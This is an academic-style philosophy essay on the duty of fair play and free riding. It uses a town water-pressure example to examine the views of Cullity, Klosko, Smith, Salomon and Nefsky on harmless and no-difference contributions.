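The first condition excludes people who merely happen to behave alike. If strangers each do something kind today, many people are better off, but the strangers aren't contributing to a shared effort that anyone else could join. The second condition separates an orchestra from its audience. No player can perform the symphony alone, but each audience member can leave the hall safely whether or not the others do.

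Under these conditions, the group needs no meeting, leader or collective decision, and its members can remain strangers. They do not need noble motives either. Taxpayers who pay only because they fear a penalty still count, as long as they intend the money to go towards public services. It is less clear whether an AI agent that restrains itself can have the necessary intention.

This affects how one counts the 950 households. Suppose 300 of them have no lawn, 100 leave the sprinkler off only to save money, and 550 hold back to keep the pressure up. Only the 550 are cooperating. Their restraint matters because if they all watered along with the existing 50, 600 sprinklers would run and the pressure would fall. Now suppose instead that 500 households have no lawn. At most 500 sprinklers could run, so the pressure would hold whatever anybody decided. Households that held back would be giving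 something up, but nobody would benefit, and those who watered would owe them nothing. So the duty arises only if people's sacrifices, taken together, produce the benefit.

Cullity also distinguishes the acting group, who perform the joint action, from the qualifying group, who have a reason to join it. People qualify if they have the feature that led the contributors to take part. In the town, this might be having a lawn and a tap on the town's supply. By the same rule, only Shetland fishermen could have this kind of reason to join the Shetland Fishermen's Association. An outsider has this kind of reason to help preserve the old buildings of Samarkand if the people doing the work see themselves as global citizens protecting humanity's heritage, but not if they see themselves as Uzbeks protecting a national heritage.

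It seems odd for the duty to depend so much on the contributors' intentions. Cullity considers a society of Blues and Greens that faces a common threat. The Greens deal with it and think of the effort as exclusively Green. Cullity accepts that the Blues are then not being unfair to the Greens by staying out, though they may have other reasons to deal with the threat and relieve the Greens of the burden. Many people would still feel that the Blues were avoiding a burden they should share. A theory that starts from benefits, as Hart's does, can explain that feeling more easily than one that starts from intentions.

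Belonging to the qualifying group gives a person a reason to join in, which is weaker than a duty. Cullity offers several tests for when they may stay out. In one, the generalisation test from his earlier work, we consider what would follow if people had to honour all similar demands. In another, we consider whether the joint action would still be worthwhile if everyone had the same reason for not joining. For example, someone on a beach whose litter blows away just as they get an emergency phone call may take the call, because if everybody there had an emergency, they should all deal with those instead of the litter.

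In the earlier example of the town, good pressure is worth 10 to each household and an evening's watering is worth 1. Suppose a family has just laid turf that will die without water in the evenings, so that watering is worth 12 to it. If that were true of everyone, each household would give up 12 to gain 10 and the ban would make no sense, so on this test the family may water. If watering were worth 8 to the family, the ban would still make sense in a town of such families, so the family would have no excuse on this test, even though it would give up eight times as much as its neighbours.

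### Compliance of 5, 50 and 95 per cent

Rawls's condition that nearly everyone must cooperate is about how many people a scheme needs, not how many are taking part. The town needs 500 households to hold back, whether 50 or 950 are doing so. If Simmons is right that free riding is just as unfair when a scheme needs only half its members to cooperate, the condition is unnecessary, but that doesn't settle how many people must already be making the sacrifice for the duty to exist.

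The table compares two imaginary towns. In one, as before, the pressure is good if at least 500 households hold back and bad otherwise. In the other, it improves gradually, and each household that holds back adds 0.01 to what the pressure is worth to everyone. The burden of holding back is 1 per household in both towns.

| Households holding back | What the pressure is worth to each household, threshold town | What it is worth, gradual town |
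| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (5%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 500 (50%) | 10 | 5 |
| 950 (95%) | 10 | 9.5 |

When 5 per cent of households in the threshold town hold back, 50 lawns are dry but nobody has a good shower. The other households don't benefit, so they have no duty of fair play. In the gradual town, the same 50 households do produce a benefit, but it is only half as large as the burden another household would take on by joining them. Arneson and Cullity think the duty requires a net gain, and on that view there is still no duty. It begins once more than 100 households are holding back, because the benefit is then greater than the burden of complying.

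At 50 per cent compliance the duty holds in both towns, and the complaint against free riders is especially strong in the threshold town. If any one of the 500 complying households turned on its sprinkler, the pressure would fall for everybody. Each complying household gets 10, and each of the 500 that water gets 11 because the others comply.

No single percentage therefore settles when the duty begins. A small minority can be enough if it achieves something. The philosophers Barrett and Raskoff, in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, argue that people who eat meat free ride on vegans, who together reduce animal suffering a great deal even if no single vegan makes a difference. They imagine a case where bacon and chicken wings cause equal suffering. Fairly small numbers of people could reduce that suffering by giving up bacon, but no number could reduce it by giving up wings. The reason to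 give up bacon is then stronger. Their argument stretches the idea of a benefit, since the animals gain most. They reply that people who care about animals get something they value, and that people who don't care can't escape an obligation by being callous.

The hardest case is 95 per cent cooperation in the threshold town, because 450 more households are restraining themselves than necessary. Cullity's own discussion of "piling on" seems to support the 50 households that water their lawns. Once a thousand people have filled a tank for thirsty men by each pouring in a pint of water, nobody has a reason to add another pint, because it would be wasted. Likewise, a person needn't join the crew of a lifeboat that already has enough rowers. By the same reasoning, a household seems to have no reason to leave its lawn dry when enough others already do.

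Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, gives what is prob­ably the best answer.

 

If a country needs only half of its eligible adults to serve in the army, the other half can stay at home, but nobody may decide for themselves to be in that half. Exemption is a benefit too, and the country should distribute it fairly, for example by lottery. Similarly, if the town's households took turns, each could water every other evening and would get 10.5 on average. Now, 950 households get 10, and 50 have taken 11 for themselves.

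The 50 might answer that they have left room for 450 more. But the others could use that room only by breaking the rule too, and there isn't enough for all 950 of them. The tank also differs because once it is full, the job is finished. Klosko similarly contrasts trees that need trimming once in ten years with national defence, which someone has to provide all the time. The town has to keep its pressure up every evening, so the question of who gets to water also comes up every evening.

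Cullity's treatment of vaccination suggests one fair way to share out exemptions. Suppose vaccinating 90 per cent of people would control a pandemic, and fewer than 10 per cent would react badly to the vaccine. The joint action worth joining exempts those who would react badly, because vaccinating them too would do no more good and would cause extra harm. By the same reasoning, the town's first exemptions should go to the families with new turf.

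### Unjust schemes and unfair shares

Simmons finds little argument in Rawls for requiring a scheme to be just, so he tries to supply some. One possibility is that nobody can have an obligation to support immoral ends. But that would rule out every scheme with an immoral purpose, not only unjust ones. It also has little to do with fair play, since the members of a criminal conspiracy have still made sacrifices for one another.

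A more promising argument is that people shouldn't owe a full share to a scheme that gives them less than a fair share. Simmons agrees, but points out that this excuses only the people whom the scheme treats badly, so those who do well out of it can't use its unfairness to others as a reason not to contribute. Simmons therefore prefers a rule on which people who accept the benefits owe a share of the burdens in proportion to the benefits they get. If the houses at the top of the town's hill got only half as much from the ban as everyone else, they might have to hold back only every other evening.

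The rule seems to have two bad results. The people an unjust scheme favours would owe it the most support, and the people it mistreats would still owe it something. Simmons replies that injustice is a strong reason to oppose a scheme and can override the duty, and that mistreated people can refuse the benefits. The second reply works only if people must accept a benefit before they owe anything. If merely receiving a benefit can create the duty, the people in the hilltop houses can't escape it by refusing, so the principle itself has to protect them. Arneson and Klosko protect them by requiring that burdens be divided fairly.

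Gangs and cartels raise a different problem, because most of the injustice falls on outsiders. Tosi compares fair play with consent. If Jones pays a hitman who then doesn't carry out the murder, one might say the agreement created no obligation, or that it created one which the duty not to murder easily overrides. The same two answers are available for a robber who runs off with the gang's loot. Either way, wicked schemes are no more of a problem for fair play than wicked agreements are for consent.

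A cartel is a scheme of restraint, since its members hold back production to keep prices high. Cullity mentions cartels as the usual example of free riding that isn't unfair, yet he also thinks that gangsters can treat their partners unfairly. His remarks on voluntary benefits suggest how both could be true. Someone who joins a holiday time-share and takes the holiday can't refuse to pay on the grounds that other members are being overcharged, because there is a useful general convention that people pay the advertised price of what they choose to take. By similar reasoning, a manufacturer that joined a cartel and then cheated on it for profit would be treating its partners unfairly. A manufacturer that never joined, and merely sold at the high price, would owe the cartel nothing, because practically everyone would be worse off if such demands were binding. Even the manufacturer that joined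 should break the agreement, because the high prices harm customers.

### Doing something else instead

Zhu and the philosopher Brookes Brown both think that someone who owes a share in a fair scheme may still choose how to repay it. They discuss John, a runner who benefits when his neighbours clean the paths every Saturday. He refuses to help but bakes them cakes each week, which they enjoy. Klosko sees nothing obviously wrong with this. He is less sure about Dolores, whose neighbours take turns driving the children to school. She dislikes driving, so she writes a poem in their honour instead.

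Klosko sets two conditions for a fair return. A person should give roughly in proportion to what the others gave up, and the benefit they receive should be worth at least as much to them as what they give. But people disagree about whether a return meets these conditions, and people, including the cooperators, tend to overrate their own efforts and judge in their own favour. Klosko imagines neighbours who trim the trees on their street and then tell Clara to paint the firehouse red. Even if her work is no harder than theirs, they chose a job they liked and gave her no say in hers.

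Klosko's solution depends on the kind of benefit. If the group can exclude people, the two sides can negotiate. A guest who would rather play the cello than bring a dish to a potluck supper can ask the organisers, and can stay away if they refuse. If the group can't exclude people but they could live without the benefit, Klosko allows them a lot of discretion. A public radio station may ask for $10 a month, but it would struggle to show that every listener gets that much out of it. He allows less discretion when people need the benefit for a decent life. Alicia, who is due for two years of military service, can't make documentaries about the army instead. Her contribution might be worth less than the others', and if everyone had the same choice, the country might be left undefended. Klosko thinks a democratic vote should settle what people owe in such cases, because it gives everyone an equal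 say, whether or not it produces the right answer.

The argument is strong for armies and weaker for showers, so Klosko might let a household water its lawn and clear the storm drains instead. But this, like John's cakes, is harmless only while most people don't do the same. If 451 more households did so, the town would have clean drains and no water pressure. The town could openly offer 450 exemptions to households willing to clear drains, but a household that exempts itself, however hard it works, takes something its neighbours had as much right to.

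People can also dispute whether everything a scheme demands is part of their share. The philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a leaking lifeboat whose passengers ask Bob for a plan. He tells them to bail out the water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts, and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi replies that people who disagree about what works often have to compromise, and can't do so if each is free to ignore the parts they think useless. If nobody will bail until the others commit to the whole plan, the boat sinks. This is a good reason to put up with some pointless rules, but a weaker reason to pay Sally, because her $50 looks like an unfair burden and not an honest mistake about how to save the boat.

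Each of these demands that a person has to accept leaves them less room to live in their own way. In *Fairness, Individuality, and Free Riding*, Morgan-Knapp (2022) worries that duties to contribute push people to conform to conventional practices so much that their individuality is threatened. He proposes that fairness exists to keep people's dealings with one another respectful. Much free riding is disrespectful and therefore unfair, but a person can, without disrespecting anybody, choose a way of life that doesn't return what the community provides. On this view, a botanist in the town who devoted her life to rare ferns that need water every evening might not be treating her neighbours unfairly, while a man who just wanted a greener lawn than theirs would be. The line may be hard to draw in practice, since the man could claim that his lawn is also his life's work.

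Cullity's account offers another way to relieve some of this pressure. For joint actions with a moral purpose, he asks whether the group would be doing wrong if all its members stopped for the same reason that the non-participant has. Volunteers who look after a park could all give it up to campaign for disability rights without doing wrong, so someone who already campaigns needn't join them. A person who declines every such cause still has to explain why they do nothing. But Cullity doesn't apply this test to joint actions that a group undertakes for its own benefit, so the botanist would have to rely on one of his other tests or persuade the town to give her one of its spare evenings.

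## Why is free riding unfair if it harms nobody?

The botanist's sprinkler doesn't affect anyone's shower, whether or not she gets her spare evening. The same is true of the 50 households that water simply because they want to. In a 1973 article on the duty to obey the law, the philosopher M. B. E. Smith argued that conduct like theirs can't be unfair, because it leaves the other households no worse off.

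### Smith's objection and the search for a harm

Smith was attacking Rawls's claim that citizens owe obedience to the fellow citizens who obey. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Smith, “Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?”*, Smith thought that people whose obedience benefits others do not thereby gain a right to those others' obedience. On this view, a neighbour in the town with a dry lawn could insist that the 50 turn off their sprinklers only if their watering affected the neighbour's interests.

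If watering did affect them, Smith would agree that it was wrong. But according to the notes in the University of Hong Kong's *Theory of Compliance*, he adds that people already have an independent duty not to harm someone in that position. The duty of fair play would then be redundant, because free riding would breach it only when someone was harmed, and the independent duty already covers those cases.

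Simmons replies with the water-pressure case. Watering may deny nobody a benefit, but it is still unfair because the household takes advantage of others who are acting in good faith. This provides a counterexample but not yet an explanation. Smith seems to assume that nobody can treat people unfairly without harming them, and Simmons rejects this because his verdict on the case seems clear to him. Someone who shares Smith's assumption will still want to know what the neighbours have lost.

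A household that waters imposes some expected harm on the others, because its sprinkler might be the 501st, but on an ordinary evening that harm is smaller than the household's gain. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the household's sprinkler were the 501st, the other 999 households would lose 10 each, or 9,990 in all. The household gains 1 by watering, so the expected harm outweighs the gain only if the chance of being the 501st is more than about one in 10,000. When only about 50 others are watering, the chance is far smaller than that.

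The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this kind of answer too weak, because most innocent acts, such as driving to the library, also carry some small expectation of harm. The answer also gives too many people a complaint. Only the 950 seem to have a grievance, but if the wrong lay in risking the water pressure, the other 49 households that water could complain too, since they also like a good shower.

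Anyone who thinks the duty exists faces a further difficulty. If one of the 50 turned off its sprinkler, it would be worse off and nobody would be better off, so why would that be an improvement? Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection and usually raise it against the view that inequality is bad in itself.

### A privilege that other people give up

For Cullity, the unfairness lies in what the free rider does, not in how much anyone ends up with. His main example is a fare-dodger on buses that use an honour system. The buses run because other riders accept that they must pay. The fare-dodger claims the privilege of riding free while depending on the others to give it up. Cullity calls this giving oneself "objectionably preferential treatment".

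This suggests an answer to the levelling-down objection. Suppose a leaking pipe waters one family's lawn every evening without lowering the water pressure. The family has good showers and green grass, just like the 50, but it has not claimed any privilege and its neighbours have nothing to complain about. The distribution is the same in both cases, so the objection to the 50 can't be about distribution alone.

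Cullity admits that the phrase about preferential treatment doesn't explain much by itself, since the treatment is objectionable only because it is unfair. To make it more precise, he asks which feature of fare-dodging makes it unfair. Someone who thinks that only accepted benefits can bind will say that it matters that the fare-dodger takes the ride. Cullity considers several ways to spell this out:

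- The fare-dodger takes a benefit without permission. But people often do this innocently. A bird-watcher may camp outside an orchard without buying any of the grower's fruit.
- The fare-dodger intends to get the benefit. But so does every passenger who pays.
- The fare-dodger intends to get the benefit without paying. But someone might board the bus expecting to pay a conductor, and decide not to pay only when no conductor appears. This is just as unfair.
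- The fare-dodger would not want everyone to do the same. But a confused fare-dodger might sincerely want everyone to stop paying, even though the buses would then stop.
- The fare-dodger deceives people. But a brazen one, who tells everybody, is still free riding.

Even if a fare-dodger harms nobody, they depend on other people's willingness to pay without being willing to pay too. A fisherman who refuses to help clean up the lake likewise depends on others' willingness to do it. This is why Cullity thinks that merely receiving a benefit can sometimes oblige a person to contribute.

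The argument isn't conclusive, because taking the benefit and not contributing to it might matter in combination even if neither is enough alone. Cullity accepts that this is possible in principle, but says his opponents need to explain how the combination works. That seems reasonable, though it only shifts the burden of proof.

The argument doesn't refute Smith either. Cullity assumes that fare-dodging is unfair and doesn't claim that people who deny this have misunderstood the word "unfair". Smith could consistently deny it, but he would then have to say that someone who rides free on a half-empty bus treats the paying passengers fairly, and I doubt many people would accept that.

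Cullity's view also raises a problem for John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. One person's tax evasion may harm nobody, yet most people think the state may punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two responses. One is that punishing evaders prevents the harm that would follow if evasion became common. The other is to accept that the state may punish some harmless wrongs.

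### Who decides what is impartial?

In 2004 and 2008, Cullity extended the idea to unfairness in general, saying that unfair actions are failures of "appropriate impartiality". In *Fairness as “Appropriate Impartiality” and the Problem of the Self-Serving Bias*, Newey (2015) explains why the word "appropriate" matters with the example of a teacher who grades essays by rolling a die. This method is perfectly impartial, but the grades aren't fair. A fair teacher ignores the students' accents and grades the quality of their essays. Cullity suggests that the aim of a practice often shows which kind of impartiality it needs, but he gives no general method for identifying it.

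Newey worries that such a vague standard lets people favour themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them. They unconsciously give extra weight to considerations that help their case, and sincerely believe the result is impartial. The bias is usually absent in simple cases, such as splitting money between two people when nothing else is known about them, but it grows as cases become more complicated.

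In one of Newey's examples, Daniel, who hopes to become a professional photographer, takes more than 500 pictures at his friend Chloe's wedding without agreeing a price first. He charges £400, less than a third of what local professionals would ask, and she refuses to pay because she wanted something simpler and expected a friend to keep the cost down. Effort, friendship and returning favours all seem relevant to a fair price, and Daniel and Chloe can each sincerely choose the mix of these that suits them. Hiring friends is not an established practice with an aim that could settle the matter.

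Newey mainly objects to Cullity using his general account to limit how much well-off people must give to relieve poverty, since they would have to judge for themselves which holidays and music lessons they could fairly keep. She does not reject the account itself. Most of the 50 households are in a much simpler position, because they get the same benefit as their neighbours, would bear the same burden, and have no special reason to be exempt. The family with new turf does have a reason, but will probably overrate it. So Newey's criticism affects claims to an exemption more than the basic duty.

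The people who hold back have the same bias and may exaggerate what others owe them. Klosko's remedy is a democratic vote, but that can't help people who hold back without any agreed rules.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People often accuse a free rider by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Salomon thinks this is a good question about littering or fare-dodging, but that some moral theories go wrong by asking it about every act.

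Act consequentialism requires people to do whatever would make things go best. Act contractualism requires them to minimize the strongest complaint against their action. Under both theories, whether an act is permissible depends on the effects of that single act. Both therefore seem to permit a person to drop a wrapper in a clean street, because the street stays pleasant and the person has one less thing to carry.

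Rule consequentialism and the usual form of contractualism avoid this result because, on both theories, the right principles are the ones that would be best if people generally accepted them. If everyone accepted a principle that permitted littering whenever one more piece made no difference, the street would be filthy. So these theories forbid littering, even on a clean street.

But if everyone accepted a principle that forbade all violence, nobody would attack anyone, and no other principle could produce a more peaceful world. The theories therefore seem to forbid violence even in self-defence, although in reality some people do attack others. Philosophers call this the ideal world problem.

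Salomon considers two repairs. The first is a principle that permits violence only in defence against someone who used it first. But if everyone accepted this principle, there would again be no violence, so the theories give no reason to prefer it to strict pacifism. They don't even give a reason to prefer it to an absurd principle that forbids violence until someone else uses it and then permits people to kill as many others as they can.

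The second repair is to imagine that only 90 per cent of people accept a principle, so there are still some attackers to defend against. This gives the right answer about violence, but in Salomon's world of harmful charities it still requires people to give, because poverty would end if 90 per cent of the well-off gave. Choosing another percentage doesn't help, because one can describe charities that do harm until that percentage of the well-off give.

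Salomon concludes that to ask the question is to object that a person is making an exception of themselves. If everyone littered, the street would be ruined, so someone who litters is relying on others to hold back. In the pacifism case, a person who fights off an attacker isn't relying on anyone else's restraint in this way.

Salomon argues that act consequentialists can use this objection too if they count the act itself as part of its outcome. Some of them already count the killing itself as a bad part of the outcome to explain why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others. Similarly, Salomon counts unfairness as bad for the people who suffer it, and thinks it is worse than the inconvenience of carrying a wrapper home.

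On this view, a free rider does make other people worse off in a sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harmless free riding seems to contradict welfarism, the view that only effects on people's welfare make acts right or wrong. Counting unfairness as a loss of welfare could remove that conflict. But it is odd to say that a sprinkler makes a family worse off when they never find out about it, and Smith would deny that there was any unfairness to count.

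### The farmer who becomes a dentist

In a 2000 article on the duty to vote, Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky raised a problem for tests that ask what would happen if everyone did the same. In one of their examples, Dalrymple wants to leave her farm and become a dentist. If everyone stopped growing food, there would be a famine, but she can reasonably reply that not everyone will. Throckmorton wants to take a short cut across a newly seeded lawn, and he can't defend himself so easily by saying that most people obey the signs to keep off.

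Brennan and Lomasky conclude that asking "What if everyone did that?" is only a rough guide. They think free riding is unfair for some other reason, and that failing this test is a sign of that unfairness. Smith had already objected that many harmless acts would be bad if everyone did them. For example, if everyone always let someone else leave the lift first, nobody would get out.

Salomon replies that the test should be what would happen if everyone acted the same way *in the same circumstances*. Suppose most people in Dalrymple's community enjoy farming. If they all pursued their dreams, as she is doing, there would still be plenty of food, so she isn't making an exception of herself. Now suppose most of them hate farming and want to leave. If they all pursued their dreams, there would be a famine, and they could fairly ask why she should be the one to go.

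The result depends on how one describes what Dalrymple is doing. If she is "becoming a dentist", there would be a famine if everyone did the same, even among people who love farming. Salomon therefore uses only descriptions of acts that would appeal to most of the people concerned. The happy farmers don't want to be dentists, so Dalrymple isn't putting her wishes ahead of theirs. Throckmorton is putting his wishes ahead of his neighbours', because they would like a short cut as much as he would.

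This gives the right answer about the happy farmers, but I think it concedes a good deal to Brennan and Lomasky. To choose the description, we have to consider whether Dalrymple would be favouring her own wishes over other people's, which is what the test was supposed to determine. The test still helps organise the question, but it doesn't seem to be what makes free riding unfair.

The verdict on the unhappy farmers is also doubtful. If they farm only because they have no other way to earn a living, they aren't holding back for anyone's sake, and Dalrymple doesn't take advantage of any sacrifice by leaving. Salomon notes that his account probably differs here from that of the philosopher Isabella Trifan, who holds that free riding is unfair when the others are willing to bear the burden of cooperating but would prefer not to. Her account seems closer to a duty of fair play, which requires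 a cooperative scheme.

The amended test gives sensible results in the town. If most households want to water and all of them do, the water pressure falls, so each of the 50 is making an exception of itself. Under the same test, watering is not unfair in the version where 500 households have no lawn.

Smith suggested a description that is harder to deal with. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he thought we should ask what would happen if people broke the law only when doing so had the best results, and he expected no disaster. A household could similarly say that it waters only when there is room for another sprinkler. If every household followed that policy perfectly, 500 would water and the pressure would hold.

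One reply is that households usually can't tell when there is room. If they all assumed that only the usual 50 were watering, all 1,000 would turn on their sprinklers. But suppose each household had a meter that showed how many sprinklers were running. The policy would then keep the pressure safe every evening, but only the first 500 households to reach their taps would get to water, even though the others wanted to just as much. The dispute would be about who gets the exemptions, and as Klosko argued about military service, people may not simply grant them to themselves.

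Motives don't matter in Salomon's test. Jan Willem Wieland, who has a Kantian account of free riding, thinks people free ride unfairly when they would refuse to do their part whatever the others preferred. Suppose Dalrymple would have left the farm whatever her neighbours wanted, and is merely lucky that they enjoy farming. Wieland thinks she has acted unfairly, while Salomon thinks she has shown a flaw in her character but has done nothing unfair.

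### A duty to supply what people need

Some philosophers think that fair play is the wrong explanation for the most important cases. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replies to three of them, Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green. They suggest that if people ought to contribute to something like national defence, it is because everyone needs it. This would be a natural duty, like Rawls's duty to support just institutions, and people would owe it to others in general. (Simmons doubts that even this duty would create an obligation to obey the law.)

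Klosko uses three people to test the suggestion that the duty is simply to help provide people with defence. Anne lives in Community C, whose members defend her. Ben lives outside the area they protect. Carl lives in another country, D-land, which has its own defences. If the suggestion were right, all three would have the same reason to contribute to C's defence. But C's members have a much stronger complaint against Anne than against Ben if neither contributes, and Carl owes his contribution to the people of D-land. Klosko concludes that what people owe, and to whom, depends partly on what they have received.

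A defender of natural duties might reply that it makes sense for everyone to support the institutions that protect the people around them. Klosko answers with the example of El Paso, Texas, which forms a single metropolitan area with Juárez in Mexico. People in Juárez badly need protection from drug cartels, yet someone in El Paso is supposed to support institutions that protect people in Bangor, Maine, and neither need nor distance explains why.

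His clean air example brings the argument back to Smith. Adam's neighbours fit catalytic converters and drive less, and he enjoys the clean air. The community is so large that nobody could detect any change if he drove as much as he liked. It is hard to see how a duty to provide others with clean air could require anything of Adam, since his restraint would not make their air noticeably cleaner. But reciprocity, the requirement to make a fair return for what one has received, does give him a reason to drive less.

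Anne may still have both duties, but the natural duty is least useful for explaining why free riding is wrong when the benefit is small. Nobody needs a powerful shower, so if the 50 households are doing something wrong, a duty to supply essential goods can't explain why.

### How much the duty weighs

Smith proposed two useful tests of a duty's strength. The first is whether an act that breaches only that duty is seriously wrong. The second is whether breaching the duty makes an act that is already wrong for another reason much worse. He thought the duty to obey the law did badly on both. Driving through a stop sign on an empty road is at most a minor wrong, and murder is hardly any worse for being illegal.

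Evening watering looks like a minor wrong too. Tax evasion, which the MIT handout raises as a difficulty for Smith, seems more serious, even if the missing money makes no noticeable difference. Perhaps this is because taxpayers give up much more than the 950 do, so the person who relies on them claims a larger privilege. On Smith's view, neither act would have any moral weight unless it harmed someone. If the duty rested on expected harm, it would be very weak in a secure scheme and grow stronger as the scheme came closer to failing.

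Cullity's principle specifies when a refusal is unfair, but not how much that unfairness counts against other considerations. Salomon treats unfairness as one consideration among several, and illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen. In a fishing community, everyone uses small nets and catches just enough to live on. If everyone switched to modern ships and large nets, the fish would run out. One fisherman could use a trawler without endangering the stock, and would spend the extra income helping the community.

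Salomon thinks using the trawler would be unfair, because the other fishermen would like one too and could ask why this fisherman should have it. Using it might still be permissible if the good it did outweighed the unfairness, but Salomon isn't sure the good would. To justify using it, an act contractualist would have to find an individual whose complaint about losing the extra help was stronger than the other fishermen's complaint about unfairness. Adding up many people's small gains would not be enough.

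Natural duties to help people usually don't require great sacrifice or risk. In Klosko's examples, April must rescue Bob from a swimming pool even if it ruins her shoes, but Dan need not enter a burning building that may collapse on him, even though Carol will die if he doesn't. A duty with this limit could hardly require military service. Christopher Wellman, who bases political obligation on a duty to rescue others from the dangers of life without a state, tries to reduce the burden by subtracting the benefits people get from the state. Klosko objects that Anne's military service makes no detectable difference to whether she is defended. She would have the benefit whether or not she served, so it can't offset the burden of serving.

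Reciprocity can require much more, because what Anne owes depends on what the others have given up and what she has received from them. If they serve for two years, she may have to do the same, provided that the defence is worth it to her. In the town it requires much less. The 950 each give up an evening's watering worth 1, and a household owes them roughly the same in return.

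## Can fairness require an act that makes no difference?

Even someone who agrees that the 50 households are being unfair may find it odd to say that not watering their lawns is their share of keeping the water pressure up. The showers already work, and leaving those lawns dry would do nothing for the pressure.

### Far from a threshold, or too small to notice

In the town, only the 501st sprinkler would lower the water pressure. About 50 are running, so one more makes no difference. Similarly, one vote in a large election changes the result only when the other votes are almost evenly split.

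Drops of Water, a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), seems to have no counterpart to the 501st sprinkler. The philosopher Julia Nefsky retells it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015). Ten thousand men in the desert are suffering from painful thirst. Nearby, ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that goes out to the men, who all get an equal amount. If most people pour in their pints, this relieves the men's suffering. But one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little to change how he feels, however much he is already getting.

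A household that waters has a tiny chance of doing a lot of damage, while a person with a pint has, at best, some chance of doing a tiny amount of good. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to solve the problem with probabilities. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) takes these two categories from a later survey by Nefsky, who doubts that expected value can deal with them.

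Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, deny that the drops are a separate problem. Suppose someone removes the pints from a full cart one at a time. If no removal ever made any man feel worse, the men would feel as well with an empty cart as with a full one, which is absurd. So some removals must make someone feel worse, and removing any given pint might do so. Nefsky accepts that people are sometimes wrong to think one act makes no difference, but she doesn't think anyone can show that they always are.

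The dispute affects the gradual town, where each household that holds back adds 0.01 to the value of the water pressure to every household. If 0.01 is a real gain, a household that holds back gives up 1 and gives the other 999 a total of 9.99, so its restraint makes a large difference. If 0.01 is too little for anyone to notice in the shower, perhaps its restraint gives them nothing.

In one respect the original town is the harder case. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another post on the same blog, discusses buffers, such as the spare stock that stops a shop from reacting to small changes in demand. It argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's change of behaviour pointless are often equally reasons for thinking the whole group's change pointless. That is true of the 50. If they all turned off their sprinklers together, nobody would have a better shower, whereas the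 ten thousand pints together relieve the men's thirst. (A developer that settles how every copy of an AI model behaves may be turning on hundreds of sprinklers at once, and may not face a no-difference case at all.)

The two cases also differ in who benefits. The 50 households get good showers from their neighbours' restraint, but people who keep their pints get nothing from those who give theirs away, so, as Nefsky points out, they are not free riding. She still finds it plausible that both kinds of conduct are wrong for the same reason, as Cullity argued in "Pooled Beneficence" (2000). If a group ought to relieve the men's suffering and some members are doing so, the rest are leaving others to meet an obligation they all share. Cullity thought each person should contribute as a matter of "pulling one's weight in what we all ought to be doing".

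The argument also applies when people restrain themselves for an outsider's sake. In another of Parfit's cases, Harmless Torturers, a thousand people can each turn the dial of an electric shock machine up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but the thousandth setting is excruciating. In Nefsky's version, each person is paid fifty dollars for turning the dial. If most people refuse the money and one person takes it, Cullity's argument implies that this person has treated the others unfairly.

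### Glover's car

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover had already rejected this kind of argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Suppose eight people are present when a car needs pushing up a hill, and six would be enough. It is unfair for two of them to sit and watch, because the other six have to push harder. But, Glover wrote, "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote". He called it "a dog-in-the-manger version of justice" to object when one person gains and the others are no worse off, after the fable of the dog that can't eat hay but won't let the ox eat it.

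Glover allowed that some acts matter more than they seem to. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he described spiraling effects, as when a party loses votes, looks like a loser, and so loses more. In the town, one green lawn might tempt the rest of the street to water too. But a household could avoid that by watering behind a high hedge, and this hardly seems fairer than watering in the open.

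On an ordinary evening, then, watering looks more like staying at home on election day than like refusing to push the car, because no neighbour has to cut back further when one of the 50 does it.

Nefsky thinks Glover misunderstands the complaint. The dog in the manger has no use for the hay, but everyone with a pint would enjoy drinking it, just as most of the town would enjoy a green lawn. The complaint is that some people rely on others to do what the whole group ought to do, and exempt themselves. Replying that unfairness matters only when it makes others worse off denies this view without giving a reason to reject it.

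She does think the car case differs importantly from the others. If one person stops pushing, the car can still reach the top, but the others have to make up the effort. Nobody has to make up for a person who keeps their pint, and the men feel just the same.

### Small and the superfluity problem

Nefsky's own objection is that an act which makes no difference doesn't seem to do any of the work. She changes the car example so that one person, Small, is an otherwise healthy adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. Even if he pushes as hard as he can, the car goes no faster and the others find it no easier, however many of them there are. It makes little sense to tell Small that pushing is his fair share of the work. Fairness might require him to do something useful instead, if he could, but pushing would just waste effort.

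Pouring in a pint looks like Small's pushing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fairness requires people to do their share of what the group ought to achieve.
2. An act can be a share of that task only if it does something towards it.
3. An act that can't make a difference does nothing towards it.
4. So fairness can't require such an act.

Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem. She rejects the conclusion because she thinks people do have a reason to add their pints. But she argues that an appeal to fairness can't supply that reason until someone has shown that the pint isn't useless.

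It doesn't solve the problem to say that keeping a pint of water is unfair when others have given theirs up. Pouring the pint on the ground would make the pint-holders just as equal as pouring it into the cart. A solution has to give people a reason to pour it into the cart, and that reason has to involve the suffering men. Otherwise, Nefsky says, "we are essentially just changing the topic".

The philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of joint action has a similar problem. For Kutz, people take part in a joint action when they act with the intention of doing their part in it. If doing their part means being useful, the superfluity problem returns. If expressing support is enough, people could do their part by wearing a T-shirt supporting the project, without giving up their water.

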